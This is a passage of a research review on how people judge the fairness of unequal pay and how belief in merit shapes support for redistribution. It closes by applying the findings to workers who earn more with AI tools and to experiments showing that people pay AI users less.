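The spectators knew that pay affects effort. When Andre asked them to estimate the effect, they slightly overestimated it, and drawing their attention to it just before they decided did not change their decisions. The average split did change when he told them what their low-paid worker would have done at the high rate, because they compensated workers who would have worked harder. Outside an experiment nobody has that information, so people judge a disadvantaged worker by what she did.

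Even with the information, many spectators would not compensate her. Andre estimates that 28 per cent of participants wanted to reward workers for what they would have done in equal circumstances, while 40 per cent wanted to reward workers for what they actually did, even if unequal circumstances had shaped it. Both groups are meritocrats, but they disagree about what merit is. Most of the rest never redistributed (16 per cent) or always wanted equal pay (15 per cent).

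Andre found the same pattern in written scenarios. In one, a black employee does not work hard for a promotion that racial discrimination already prevents him from getting. 81 per cent of participants thought the circumstances were unfair, but 96 per cent thought the unequal outcome was fair. When a person who had grown up in poverty made little effort in life, the figures were 73 and 82 per cent. This fits Weiner's theory that people blame others for things those others seem able to control, since effort looks like a choice even when there was little reason to make it.

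Some people may prefer to correct unequal circumstances in advance. Grimalda and a co-author asked spectators in five European countries about two workers whose wages differed by luck. The spectators could equalise the wages before work began (a simple form of predistribution), equalise incomes afterwards (redistribution), or do neither. About 39 per cent equalised wages, 26 per cent equalised incomes and 35 per cent did neither. The share who did neither ranged from 24 per cent in Germany to 45 per cent in Poland.

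### How little merit it takes

Most real incomes mix luck and merit. In *The merit primacy effect* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2017), 1,005 American online workers acted as spectators for pairs who had worked for ten minutes. In the mixed versions, a lottery and a test of skill each decided part of each pair's $6, in proportion to the minutes spent on each task. If one minute in ten went to the test, the test decided 60 cents and the lottery the other $5.40. Cappelen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the same worker had won both, so the starting split was always $6 and $0.

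| What decided the $6 | Average share left to the winner | Spectators who split it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery only | 55% | 68% |
| 90% lottery, 10% test | 68% | 22% |
| 10% lottery, 90% test | 79% | 18% |
| Test only | 72% | 28% |

When a test decided a tenth of the money and luck decided the rest, spectators let the winner keep 68 per cent. That was close to the 72 per cent they let her keep when the test decided everything, and well above the 57 per cent she would have kept if they had weighted luck and merit by the share of the money each decided.

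The third row is odder, because a little luck seems to have made spectators more generous than pure merit did. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency. Another possibility is that some spectators gave the winner in the mixed versions credit for beating her partner twice, at the lottery and at the test. That could also explain part of the fall in the second row, from 68 to 22 per cent, in the share of spectators who split the money evenly, but probably not all of it.

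Cappelen and colleagues suggest that this is why some people accept the incomes of the richest 1 per cent while agreeing that luck played a part in them. They also point out that critics often argue that these incomes have nothing to do with merit. If the experiment is a good guide, that is the stronger argument, because a fortune shown to be mostly luck would still keep much of its legitimacy.

*Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes experiments in which more than 7,000 Americans, acting as spectators, decided how much of a winner's money to give to the runner-up. About a third gave the runner-up nothing, and on average winners kept about two-thirds. Spectators accepted much more inequality when the winner had done better than when she had been lucky, even if she had won by the smallest possible margin. A larger margin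 increased their acceptance only a little, so most spectators seem to have cared mainly about who did better, not by how much.

In *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, Freyer and Guenther (2025) had 543 American spectators divide $10 between two people. Either the two had done tasks themselves, or each had a real-life friend who had done the tasks for them. When a random draw had set the starting split, spectators removed about 80 per cent of the gap. They removed about 5 per cent when the split matched the number of tasks each person had done, and about 8 per cent when it matched the number each person's friend had done.

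A meritocrat faces a conflict in the case of the friends. Neither friend did any work, which suggests an even split, but an even split takes away what the harder worker earned for her friend. Most spectators sided with the harder worker. Many of those who recognised the conflict wrote that neither friend was entitled to anything, so the workers' claims mattered more.

Freyer and Guenther do not present their experiment as a test of attitudes to inheritance, because inheritances are much larger and their workers did not choose how to pass on the money. The friendship between workers and recipients may also have affected the results. In two earlier studies they cite, workers earned money for strangers, and people responded much as they did to luck.

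Their experiment also started from a different split than the others. Pay was already proportional to effort, so a meritocrat could leave it unchanged, and 76 per cent of spectators counted as meritocrats. Almås and colleagues started every pair at $6 and $0 and classed 37.5 per cent of American spectators as meritocrats. In Andre's study, the two kinds of meritocrat add up to 68 per cent. Meritocrats were the largest group in all three studies, but their estimated share depends heavily on the design.

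### Future managers

Most spectators in these studies will never set anyone's pay. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of choice to 271 MBA students at Cornell University, nine in ten of whom wanted to be managers. The students' implemented inequality was 0.43 when a coin flip had decided who got the $6 and 0.61 when performance had decided it. The averages across four samples of the American public were 0.29 and 0.57, respectively.

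The students were therefore noticeably more generous to lucky winners and only slightly more generous to better workers. For luck, though, they differed clearly from only two of the four samples. One of the other two was the American group in Almås and colleagues' study.

The students cared much more about waste than the public did. When every dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents, the inequality the students implemented rose by 0.21. The public barely reacted to the same loss in Almås and colleagues' experiment. The difference is statistically clear. Cornell undergraduates studying business responded nearly the same way as the students. This response may not be limited to business schools, because Americans with household incomes above $100,000 in Almås and colleagues' data also left more inequality when redistribution was costly.

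About 23 per cent of the students were libertarians, 23 per cent meritocrats and 10 per cent egalitarians, while the other 44 per cent fit none of these usual types. Many in this last group gave the loser of the coin flip some of the money, but less than half, and gave the loser of the performance contest even less. They behaved like meritocrats who think a lucky winner should keep a bonus.

Preuss and colleagues suggest that the preferences of future elites could help keep American inequality high, since other research finds that policy follows the views of the affluent more than the average citizen's. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from students at one university. It doesn't show whether business school makes people more tolerant of inequality or attracts people who already are. It also doesn't show whether the students will feel the same once they run companies.

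### Rich and poor as judges

Unlike most people who vote on taxes, spectators have nothing to gain from their decisions. Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues found that belief in merit lowers the demand for redistribution only among the rich, so the spectator studies probably explain less about how poor people vote.

Poor people do reward merit, however, when they act as spectators. Grimalda and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino recruited Americans from the bottom and top fifths of the income distribution. Each participant decided how much money to move from a real entrepreneur earning more than $100,000 to a real person earning less than $10,000. The researchers varied what participants read about the pair to see which details changed their decisions.

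The poor person's effort mattered most. Participants transferred about 3.7 percentage points less of the entrepreneur's money if the poor person worked fewer than six hours a day, and about 2.1 points less if the entrepreneur worked more than ten. Poor and rich participants weighed both facts almost identically. Whether the entrepreneur had founded or inherited the firm changed the transfer by less than one point.

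The researchers also tested whether people take less money from entrepreneurs who benefit others. Having a firm that employed more than 1,000 people or held more than 180 patents made almost no difference. Giving to charity mattered only to poor participants, who took about 3 points less from entrepreneurs who donated.

The two studies are consistent if poor people use merit to judge individuals but not to decide how much redistribution they want overall. But the details changed transfers by only a few points, so most of each decision must have depended on something else.

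Poor participants focused more on whether the other poor person deserved help than on whether the rich deserved their money. If the same holds for people who lose work to AI, their neighbours' opinions of how hard they tried could matter more than anyone's opinion of the founders of AI companies.

### From six dollars to a fortune

People's choices in these experiments are linked to their political views. Almås and colleagues found that spectators who left more inequality were also more opposed to equalising incomes in society, and the link was equally strong in both countries. Freyer and Guenther found a similar link with views on income tax, estate tax and unemployment insurance, and NHH reports one with support for higher taxes on top earners. Almås and colleagues asked their question straight after the experiment, so some people may have matched their answers to the choices they had just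 made. Even so, the choices seem to reflect views that people also hold outside the experiment.

The size of the inequality is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to AI. Implemented inequality is 1 whether the richer person has $6 or $6 billion, as long as the other has nothing, but people may judge the two cases differently. The losing worker in Almås and colleagues' experiment still had her $2 fee and did not need the prize to pay rent. These studies used prizes of around $5 to $10, so they don't show whether people think some sums are too large for anyone to deserve.

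The spectators also knew what had caused the gap, whereas the public has to decide whether a founder's billions came from talent, long hours, early access to computing power or a rising stock market. People who agree about fairness can still disagree about that. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people do once they have settled on a cause than of which cause they will choose. Researchers can use the same method to study gaps between workers who use AI and workers who do not, but the same limitation applies.

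Finally, the winners in most of these studies had beaten another worker at the same task. A founder and a cleaner do not compete with each other, and much of the founder's wealth is capital income or rising share values. An investor in an AI company looks more like the friend in Freyer and Guenther's experiment, who received money because somebody else had worked. Spectators let her keep nearly all of it, but she was a real friend of the worker. Engineers seldom know their shareholders, and when workers in the earlier studies earned money for strangers, people treated that money much more like luck.

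## Whether rising inequality strengthens or weakens belief in merit

Voters have to judge whether luck or effort caused the gap between rich and poor, and their own earlier choices affect the answer. People who expect hard work to pay tend to vote for low taxes, which give them more reason to work hard, so effort then explains more of the gap. Where people put success down to luck, they can end up voting for higher taxes that weaken the incentive to work, and luck then explains more of the gap. Economists have modelled this feedback in several ways, and sociologists have tried to measure part of it by studying whether belief in merit grows or shrinks as inequality rises.

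### Learning from one family's history

In the 1950s and 1960s, people's votes depended on their parents' income as well as their own. *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics* (Piketty, 1995) cites averages for six Western democracies. Left-wing parties won 72 per cent of low-income voters whose parents had also had low incomes, but only 49 per cent of low-income voters with high-income parents. Among high-income voters, they won 38 per cent of those with low-income parents and 24 per cent of those with high-income parents. If voters had cared only about their own tax bills, their parents' income would not have affected their votes.

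Piketty's explanation is that voters share the same idea of fairness but have learned different things about how the economy works. His model has two levels of income, and a child's chance of reaching the higher one is

chance of a high income = π + θe

Here e is the child's effort, θ is how much each unit of effort helps, and π is the chance the child would have without trying. Children of high-income parents have a larger π (π₁) than children of low-income parents (π₀). All voters want to help children from poorer families, but they know that taxes discourage effort. The tax rate that balances the two is

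t = H(π₁ − π₀) ÷ [a(y₁ − y₀)θ²]

where H is the share of children with high-income parents, y₁ − y₀ is the gap between the two incomes, and a is larger when people find effort less of a burden.

In the model, voters want higher taxes the more they think family background matters relative to effort. Because θ, the effectiveness of effort, is squared, a voter who thinks effort is half as effective wants four times the tax rate, provided she assumes everyone else shares her view. A wider income gap by itself lowers the preferred tax, because a larger reward makes effort respond more to taxes. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that people value an extra dollar equally whether they are rich or poor.

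Each family learns about effort only from its own successes and failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child from a poor family has a 10 per cent chance of a high income without effort, and that each unit of effort adds one percentage point. A family that knows this puts in 40 units and succeeds half the time. Another family thinks the chance without effort is 20 per cent and that each unit adds only half a percentage point. It puts in 20 units and expects to succeed 30 per cent of the time. Its true chance is also 30 per cent (10 plus 20), so its experience won't show that it is wrong. It could find out only by working much harder for a long time, which it sees no reason to do.

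Families who believe in effort work harder, become well-off more often and vote for lower taxes, so support for lower taxes is more common among the well-off. Piketty also points to Italian data in which more than 80 per cent of voters with left-wing parents voted for left-wing parties, whatever their own class. But success does not always strengthen a family's belief in effort, because someone who did well after barely trying may conclude that effort matters less.

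The middle voter sets the country's tax rate, so the rate depends on how many families hold each belief. Two otherwise identical countries can keep different tax rates indefinitely, low where most families believe effort pays off and high where most doubt it. Many outcomes in between are also stable. Piketty suggests that Americans formed their beliefs in the nineteenth century, when their society was more mobile, and kept them after mobility had become similar to Europe's. His model assumes that the true value of effort stays fixed, so it is little help in predicting how quickly families would notice if AI changed that value.

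### Taxing luck

Piketty's voters can be wrong about effort for generations. Alesina and Angeletos (2005), in *Fairness and Redistribution*, showed that two countries can hold opposite beliefs and both be right. In their model, a person's income is

income = (talent × effort) + luck

Luck includes connections and corruption as well as chance. Voters think people deserve what talent and effort bring them, but not what luck brings. The government taxes all income at one rate, t, and shares the money out equally. It cannot tell one person's luck from her effort, so any tax takes deserved income along with undeserved income. The injustice that remains is

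injustice = t² × F + (1 − t)² × L

F is the variance (a measure of spread) in income that comes from talent and effort, and L is the variance that comes from luck. A higher tax increases t² × F, because it shrinks gaps that people earned, and reduces (1 − t)² × L, because it shrinks gaps that they did not. Injustice is lowest when

t = L ÷ (F + L)

The fair tax rate therefore equals luck's share of the variance in income. If that share rises from 30 to 70 per cent, so does the fair rate. The table sets the total variance at 100 and shows the injustice left at different tax rates.

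| Tax rate | Injustice if luck's share is 30% | Injustice if luck's share is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 70 |
| 30% | 21 | 37 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 37 | 21 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 |

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured luck's share of income differences, with or without AI. The rule also holds only if taxes do not change how much people earn and voters care only about fairness.

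AI could raise luck's share if incomes came to depend more on, say, who happened to own stock in the right company. AI could also lower luck's share by multiplying the output of the most talented workers while doing little for the rest, in which case F would grow and the fair tax would fall.

Even if luck's share rose, voters would change the tax only if they noticed. Alesina and Angeletos assume that people know the true sources of income, the assumption most likely to fail for AI. If luck's share rose to 70 per cent while voters still thought it was 30, they would keep the tax at 30 per cent. By the voters' own standard, injustice would then be 37 when it could have been 21. The winners of Fehr and Vollmann's unequal typing contest gave effort most of the credit, which shows how people could make this mistake.

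Some voters might also know how much inequality comes from luck and not mind. In the model, everyone objects to inequality caused by luck, but many spectators in the experiments accepted a gap that came from a lottery, or mostly from luck and a little from merit.

### How the same economy can settle on low or high taxes

In the full model, people decide how much to study or invest before they know the tax, so the tax they expect affects how much of the gap comes from talent and effort. Alesina and Angeletos describe an extreme version in which people choose all their effort in advance. If they expect a tax rate of t, the variance from talent and effort shrinks to (1 − t)² times what it would be without taxes, while the variance from luck stays the same.

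Suppose that talent and effort would produce a variance of 100 without taxes, luck produces a variance of 16, and voters set the tax rate equal to luck's share of the total. If people expect a 20 per cent tax, the variance from talent and effort falls to 64. Luck then accounts for 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent, so voters choose the tax that everyone expected. If people expect a 90 per cent tax, the variance from talent and effort falls to 1. Luck then accounts for 16 out of 17, or 94 per cent, so voters choose a 94 per cent tax, and the rate keeps climbing towards 100. The same economy can therefore settle on low taxes, with most inequality coming from talent and effort, or on high taxes, with nearly all the remaining inequality coming from luck. In less extreme versions of the example, voters stop short of taxing everything.

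A larger role for luck can eliminate the low-tax outcome. In this version, low taxes are stable only while the variance from luck is less than a quarter of the variance that talent and effort would produce without taxes. If luck's variance rises from 16 to 30, voters who had expected a 20 per cent tax choose 32 per cent, then 39, then 45, and the rate continues to rise. In theory, a fairly small increase in luck could therefore cause a large change in policy. Alesina and Angeletos do not treat the numbers in their example as quantitative estimates. They present the feedback as a way for small differences between countries to grow, not as a full explanation of why Europe and the United States differ.

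They do offer some evidence for the link between belief and policy. Across 29 countries, those that scored a tenth of the scale higher on belief in luck had social spending that was higher by about 3 per cent of GDP on average. The correlation fits their model, but it would also appear if living in a generous welfare state led people to think of success as luck.

Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution, a Comment*, showed a gap in the argument with an example in which the same model has two outcomes even though luck plays no part in anyone's income. Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013), in their reply, also titled *Fairness and Redistribution*, accepted the example but attributed the two outcomes to a different cause. When the deciding voter earns less than average, she gains from taxing richer people, but her sense of fairness restrains her. If people expect high taxes,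 they work less, which leaves less earned income that she would feel bad about taxing, so she votes for higher taxes. For AI, this means a country could move to high taxes without its voters deciding that the rich were lucky. They might just earn less than average and see less unfairness in taxing the rich.

### Believing in effort to keep going

*Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) quotes a poor cleaner as typical of people who work to keep believing that effort pays. She told an interviewer that she doubted executives deserved $60,000 salaries for just sitting at their desks, but then said that perhaps they had a lot of writing to do and did deserve the money.

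They argue that the belief is useful. Most people struggle to work hard now for a distant reward, and someone who expects effort to pay well will try harder. Parents who want their children to study have a similar reason to play down evidence that life is unfair. In the model,

effort = a × β × (1 − t) × r

where a is larger when people find effort easier, β is willpower (1 for someone with perfect self-control and less for everyone else), t is the tax rate, and r is how well the person believes effort pays. When people receive bad news about r, they can accept it or, at some cost, forget it or keep it from their children.

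For people with weak enough willpower, the benefit of forgetting bad news about effort is proportional to (1 − t)², where t is the tax rate. That factor is 0.16 at a tax rate of 60 per cent and 0.64 at 20 per cent, so people gain four times as much from optimism in the low-tax country. Taxes therefore affect beliefs, and beliefs affect votes. Poor people who are optimistic about effort want lower taxes than pessimistic ones, because they expect to move up and think taxes waste more output. If 80 per cent of the population is poor, the poor pessimists form a majority only when more than 62.5 per cent of people remember the bad news.

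The model then has two possible outcomes, which Bénabou and Tirole call "American" and "European". In the American outcome, people ignore discouraging evidence, vote for low taxes and work more. They are also more likely to blame poverty on laziness, since they think effort usually works. In the European outcome, people accept the evidence, vote for a larger welfare state and work less. The labels exaggerate the contrast, but surveys from the period found that 60 per cent of Americans and 26 per cent of Europeans thought the poor were lazy or lacked willpower, although the poorest fifth worked similar hours in both places.

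In Bénabou and Tirole's model, new technology can have the opposite effect to the one in Alesina and Angeletos' model. They consider a rise in the payoff to success, such as the higher return to education since about 1980. A larger payoff makes motivation more valuable, which gives people more reason to believe in effort, and it also makes taxes more costly. If the change is large enough, the welfare state can collapse even though effort is no more likely to succeed than before. AI that greatly raised skilled users' pay could strengthen belief in merit in this way while widening inequality. AI that left ordinary workers with little to work towards would weaken that belief, much as the Great Depression did in their account.

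### Comparing countries and following them over time

Under both Alesina and Angeletos' model and Bénabou and Tirole's, belief in effort should be stronger in low-tax countries, which are often more unequal. Mijs (2019), in *The paradox of inequality*, found that belief in hard work was stronger in more unequal countries. He used surveys of 49,383 people in 23 countries, mostly in Europe and the English-speaking world, between 1987 and 2012. The surveys asked how important hard work was for getting ahead, a measure of descriptive meritocratic belief. He scored the answers from 0 to 100 and compared them with each country's Gini coefficient, also on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 100.

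A country with a Gini coefficient one point higher scored 0.58 points higher on belief in hard work. People in a country as unequal as the United States, with a Gini coefficient of about 44, would therefore score about 12 points above people in a country like Austria, at about 23. People in more unequal countries were not reliably more concerned about inequality, and people who believed in hard work were less concerned than others. Mijs suggested that inequality separates rich and poor people into different neighbourhoods and schools, so neither group sees how far family money shapes the other's life.

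His evidence on change over time was weaker. When a country's inequality rose between one survey and the next, belief in hard work fell by 0.14 points for each Gini point, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among the nine countries surveyed in both the late 1980s and about 2009, he found a rise of 0.64. The country averages he published show that this longer comparison may depend heavily on one country.

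| Country | Change in Gini coefficient | Change in belief in hard work |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | +9.8 | +47.6 |
| Hungary | +6.4 | +11.2 |
| Austria | +4.8 | −0.3 |
| United Kingdom | +4.3 | −0.3 |
| United States | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| Italy | +0.9 | +6.7 |
| Switzerland | −3.4 | +1.7 |
| Germany | −4.6 | +11.2 |
| Australia | −9.2 | +4.1 |

Poland was still communist in 1987, and the end of communism is an obvious reason for both its wider gap and its people's new faith in hard work. Without Poland, belief rose by an average of 4.6 points in the five countries where inequality grew and 5.7 points in the three where it shrank. These are raw averages, but Mijs adjusted his estimate for economic growth and people's circumstances, so his result might hold without Poland. He also found that people who had seen inequality grow since they turned 18 believed more strongly in hard work. But he warned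 against reading his comparison of countries as cause and effect, since strong belief in merit may allow inequality to grow.

Ehmes and Gangl (2026), in *The paradox of inequality that isn't*, studied 39 rich democracies over three decades and found no sign that people in more unequal countries believe more strongly in merit. Within countries, belief in merit declined moderately as inequality rose, a result that held up across their tests. The share of sceptics also grew, so rising inequality seems to divide people over merit as well as lower average belief in it.

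Comparing countries and following them over time can give opposite answers because countries differ in many lasting ways besides inequality. In an invented example, country A has a Gini coefficient of 45 and a belief score of 90, and country B has 25 and 65. Inequality then rises by 5 points in both, and belief falls by 2, leaving A at 50 and 88 and B at 30 and 63. Belief is stronger in the more unequal country in both years, even though it fell in each country as inequality rose. A lasting gap like the one between A and B could come from religion, from a history of open land and immigration, or from one of the self-sustaining loops in the economists' models.

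Studies that follow countries over time also have problems. A recession or a change of government can shift both inequality and belief, and people may take decades to react to rising inequality. Ehmes and Gangl's estimate is still the better guide for AI, because the question is what happens inside a country as its inequality changes.

The studies also control for different things. Mijs accounted for whether people had better or worse jobs than their fathers, while Ehmes and Gangl accounted only for people's current position. If a wider gap leaves fewer people better off than their parents, and those who don't move up lose faith in hard work, a study that compares only people with similar mobility will not detect that loss.

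In *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society* (2026), a Goethe University Frankfurt press release about his project, Gangl says the main reason for the disagreement is that Mijs inadvertently answered a different question, about how people who have or have not moved up see merit in more and less equal societies. On this reading, people who succeed in a very unequal country are especially likely to credit their own effort. The release comes from Gangl's own university, but it adds that Mijs, who sits on the journal's editorial board, congratulated the two researchers. The disagreement over change within countries is smaller than the titles suggest, since Mijs's own estimate from one survey to the next was also slightly negative.

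Both studies measure inequality in income rather than wealth, so they would miss most of the largest AI fortunes. Mijs's surveys end in 2012 and the Frankfurt project's database ends at the outbreak of COVID-19, so neither covers the AI boom. Pew's American trend data from 2019 to 2026 partly cover it.

### The gap people see

People can react only to inequality they notice, or think they notice. *Economic Inequality Perception Dampens Meritocratic Belief in China* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared perceived and measured inequality using data on 19,641 people who answered a national survey in both 2018 and 2020. Those who thought in 2018 that China's wealth gap was more serious believed less in merit two years later, even after the researchers accounted for their 2018 beliefs about merit. The Gini coefficient of their province made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted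 for the province's economy and for people's age, sex and status.

The link between perceived inequality and belief in merit was small, at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for people's own earlier belief. Belief in merit was also poorly measured. The measure combined four questions, on whether hard work pays off, whether talent pays off, whether there are opportunities to live better, and whether connections matter more than ability, but the answers were barely correlated. Poor measurement tends to make links look weaker, so the true link may be stronger.

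Experiments gave larger effects. Zhu and colleagues asked 140 people in China to imagine living on a middle income in an invented society called Bimboola. Some read that incomes there were far apart, and others that they were closer together. Belief that merit decides who succeeds in Bimboola averaged 4.54 on a seven-point scale in the unequal version and 5.23 in the more equal one. In a second experiment, with 299 people, they assigned each participant to the top or the bottom of Bimboola. Inequality lowered average belief in merit from 5.08 to 4.01 among those at the bottom, and from 5.10 to 4.73 among those at the top.

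In a third experiment, 218 people watched a video that described inequality in their society as either rising or not. Those told it was rising thought the distribution of income and wealth was less fair, and this accounted for much of the link between perceived inequality and weaker belief in merit. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives the same group averages, 4.54 and 5.23, for this experiment as for the first. Both are above the overall average it reports, 4.17, so the paper probably repeats the earlier figures by mistake. The order of events is also uncertain, since the Mannheim research on belief in a just world suggests that people who already doubt merit may see a gap as larger.

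Researchers disagree about whom inequality discourages most. *Does Inequality Blur Class Lines?*, a conference paper, considers whether inequality makes poorer people more aware of the obstacles they face or gives rich people more power to spread the idea that success is earned. The Chinese evidence favours the first possibility, since perceived inequality weakened belief in merit among people who placed themselves in the lower or middle class but had no clear effect on the upper class. Mijs's comparison of countries slightly favours the second, since it found a stronger link between inequality and belief in hard work among working-class people than among the lower middle class.

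People who lose faith in merit may still not vote for more redistribution, although the models assume they will. Studies that Mijs reviews found that Americans who learned how unequal their country was became more concerned about inequality but mostly kept their views on policy. In an experiment by the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump, Swedes and Americans who learned the true size of the income gap preferred a gap up to 50 per cent larger than those who had not learned it. They seem to have adjusted their idea of a fair gap towards the actual one. Another study by Gangl's project, also summarised by Goethe University Frankfurt, found that people in more unequal countries are more likely to feel that politicians do not listen to them. Voters who no longer believe that the rich earned their money may therefore also doubt that politicians will tax it.

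## How people judge workers who earn more by using AI

Two people at the same firm each spend eight hours writing reports. Anna has an AI tool and finishes 30, while Ben has no tool and finishes 10. The firm pays $10 a report, so Anna initially gets $300 and Ben gets $100. A third person with no stake can change how the $400 is split.

An egalitarian gives each worker $200, and a libertarian leaves the firm's payments unchanged. A meritocrat's choice depends on what counts as merit. If merit is output, Anna keeps $300 because she wrote three-quarters of the reports. If merit is effort, and hours are a fair measure of effort, each worker has earned $200.

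The four views lead to only two different splits here, but they would lead to more if the facts changed. If Ben had gone home after four hours, someone who rewards effort would give him $133, while the egalitarian would still give him $200. If the firm had given Anna the whole $400, the libertarian would let her keep it, while someone who rewards output would move $100 to Ben.

It may also matter how Anna got the tool. The firm might have drawn lots for a single licence, or she might have paid $40 for a day's use. Or the tool might have been free to everyone, and she might have spent 40 hours of her own time learning to use it well. That adds two hours to each day's effort if the 40 hours are spread over the next 20 working days.

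| What the third person rewards | Anna won the tool in a draw | Anna paid $40 for it | Anna studied to master it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: equal shares (egalitarian) | $200 / $200 | $220 / $180 | $200 / $200 |
| Nothing: the starting split stands (libertarian) | $300 / $100 | $300 / $100 | $300 / $100 |
| Output | $300 / $100 | $300 / $100 | $300 / $100 |
| Effort | $200 / $200 | $220 / $180 | $222 / $178 |

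When Anna bought the tool, both the egalitarian and the person who rewards effort refund her $40 and divide the other $360 equally. When she studied, she put in 10 hours to Ben's 8, so the person who rewards effort gives her 10/18 of the money.

People who reward output could disagree about the draw. Some would pay for the finished reports. Others would consider what Ben could have written with the same licence, like the participants in Andre's experiments who rewarded workers for what they would have done in equal circumstances. If Ben could have written 30 reports, they would pay the two equally. They would accept Anna's $300 more readily if she had mastered a tool that Ben could also have learned. If she had bought the tool, their judgment might depend on whether Ben could have afforded it. Part of her extra pay would then be a return on something she owns, which makes it more like capital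 income.

### When chance decides who gets the tool

The closest experiment to the draw is the one in which Preuss and colleagues multiplied workers' output by random numbers. In their model, a spectator who wants to reward performance but cannot observe it gives the loser

loser's share = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where f is the share she thinks fair for the worse performer, and p is the probability that the winner really did perform better. Suppose she thinks the worse performer should get 25 per cent. If she is certain that the better worker won, the loser gets 25 per cent. If p is one half, the loser gets 50 per cent. A tool that triples output would let Anna beat almost anyone of similar ability, so her win says very little about who worked better. That puts p close to one half, and the split should be close to even.

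Real spectators, by contrast, underrated small advantages, so they would probably be too generous to a worker whose tool made her 20 per cent faster. Preuss and colleagues describe similar results from other researchers' experiments. Spectators only partly made up for differences in job offers or training, and they accepted more inequality when luck decided who was allowed to work than when it decided pay directly. An employer who gives AI licences to only some staff is also deciding who gets access, and the public may accept much of the resulting pay gap.

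*An Experimental Investigation of AI Fairness in Education* (Cartwright, 2024) is a registered experiment in China in which participants divide 600 points between two students, one who used AI and scored all the points and one who did not use it and scored none. Depending on the version of the experiment, the rules encourage AI, ban it, require only one student to use it, or let the students choose. The registration lists no results.

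### The AI penalty

In experiments where workers' output was equal, people have paid AI users less than other workers for the same job. If effort is measured in hours, none of the four views predicts this. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues reported 11 experiments with 3,846 participants in *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025). They extended the work to 13 experiments with 4,956 participants in *The AI Penalty* (2026) and again found that people consistently cut the pay of workers who used AI.

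In the first of the original 11 experiments, 303 people imagined running a small business that had usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer estimated that an ad would take about an hour. Half the participants also read that they had agreed to the designer's request to use an AI system. Those participants offered $33 on average, and the others offered $47. The table gives results from this experiment and three others.

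| What participants decided | AI not mentioned | Worker used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new freelance designer | $47 | $33 |
| Fee for a designer they had worked with for four years | $53 | $40 |
| Bonus for a freelance designer | $27 | $15 |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 |
| Real bonus for a gig worker | $3.27 | $2.28 |

The cuts range from about a quarter to a half. For most of the imaginary fees and bonuses, the effect was between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Neither a salaried job nor a long working relationship reduced the effect.

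Imaginary employers may have had reasons unrelated to deservingness for paying AI users less. A business owner might think that an ad made with AI is cheap to produce, or that she could have made it herself. Two experiments with real payments largely avoid this problem because the researchers paid the bonuses. They had 60 online workers write short posts promoting an invented coffee maker, some with ChatGPT and some without, and picked four posts of similar length and quality. Then 140 participants acting as managers divided a $1 bonus among the four writers. The researchers randomly labelled two of the writers as having used AI, whether or not they had. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two received 65 cents.

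In the other experiment, each of 505 managers saw only one post and could award its writer up to $5. The penalty was 30 per cent, or about 0.65 standard deviations. The labels were assigned at random, so differences in the quality of the posts cannot explain it. This is the best evidence that the penalty is real, although it comes from strangers judging a very short piece of work.

Anna could still earn more than Ben despite the penalty. If the third person valued each of her reports at 30 per cent less than Ben's, her 30 reports would count as 21 against his 10, and she would get $271 to his $129. This is only an illustration, because most of the experiments held output constant. In the one that described a slight rise in productivity, 79 per cent of participants would have raised employees' pay when they were not told the cause, and 52 per cent would have done so when the cause was AI tools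 that the employer had provided.

### Effort and agency

Kim and colleagues first explained the penalty as a result of people giving workers less credit for work done with AI. In one experiment, participants thought an AI-assisted designer deserved less credit for an ad, and this accounted for about $6 of an $11 pay cut. But participants answered the questions about credit after setting the pay, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

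The 2026 version separates judgements of how much effort the worker made from judgements of agency, which Kim and colleagues define as how far the worker was the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control of the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. Someone who writes an argument herself and has AI tidy the grammar should therefore lose less pay than someone who has AI write the argument and then tidies the grammar.

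Observers often do not know which of these happened. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers who hear only that someone used AI seem to assume it reduced the person's agency. The article describes a worker who spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI. She then received a lukewarm annual review. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but it is consistent with the experiments.

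In another of the original experiments, participants offered $48.60 to a designer who worked alone, $35.30 to one who used AI and $53.60 to one who worked with another designer. Kim and colleagues conclude that people penalise the use of AI, not assistance in general. However, participants may have offered more for the pair because they expected the fee to cover two people, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of human help.

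Contracts seem to limit the penalty. Some participants read that their company had always paid a $100 bonus for extra tasks, and others read that the designer's contract promised it. The part of the cut that came from giving the designer less credit was about $27 when the bonus was customary and $17 when it was in the contract. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to $20. Kim and colleagues argue that the penalty could widen wage gaps, because low-paid workers are less likely to have fixed terms. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure wages in real firms.

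### Paying to punish AI users

Some people will give up their own money to reduce what AI users earn. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid British workers 20p for each of five grids in which they correctly counted an emoji. Some workers could press a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right. A separate sample of 491 adults, recruited to resemble the British population, then received 40p each, which they could spend to destroy workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, which nobody received.

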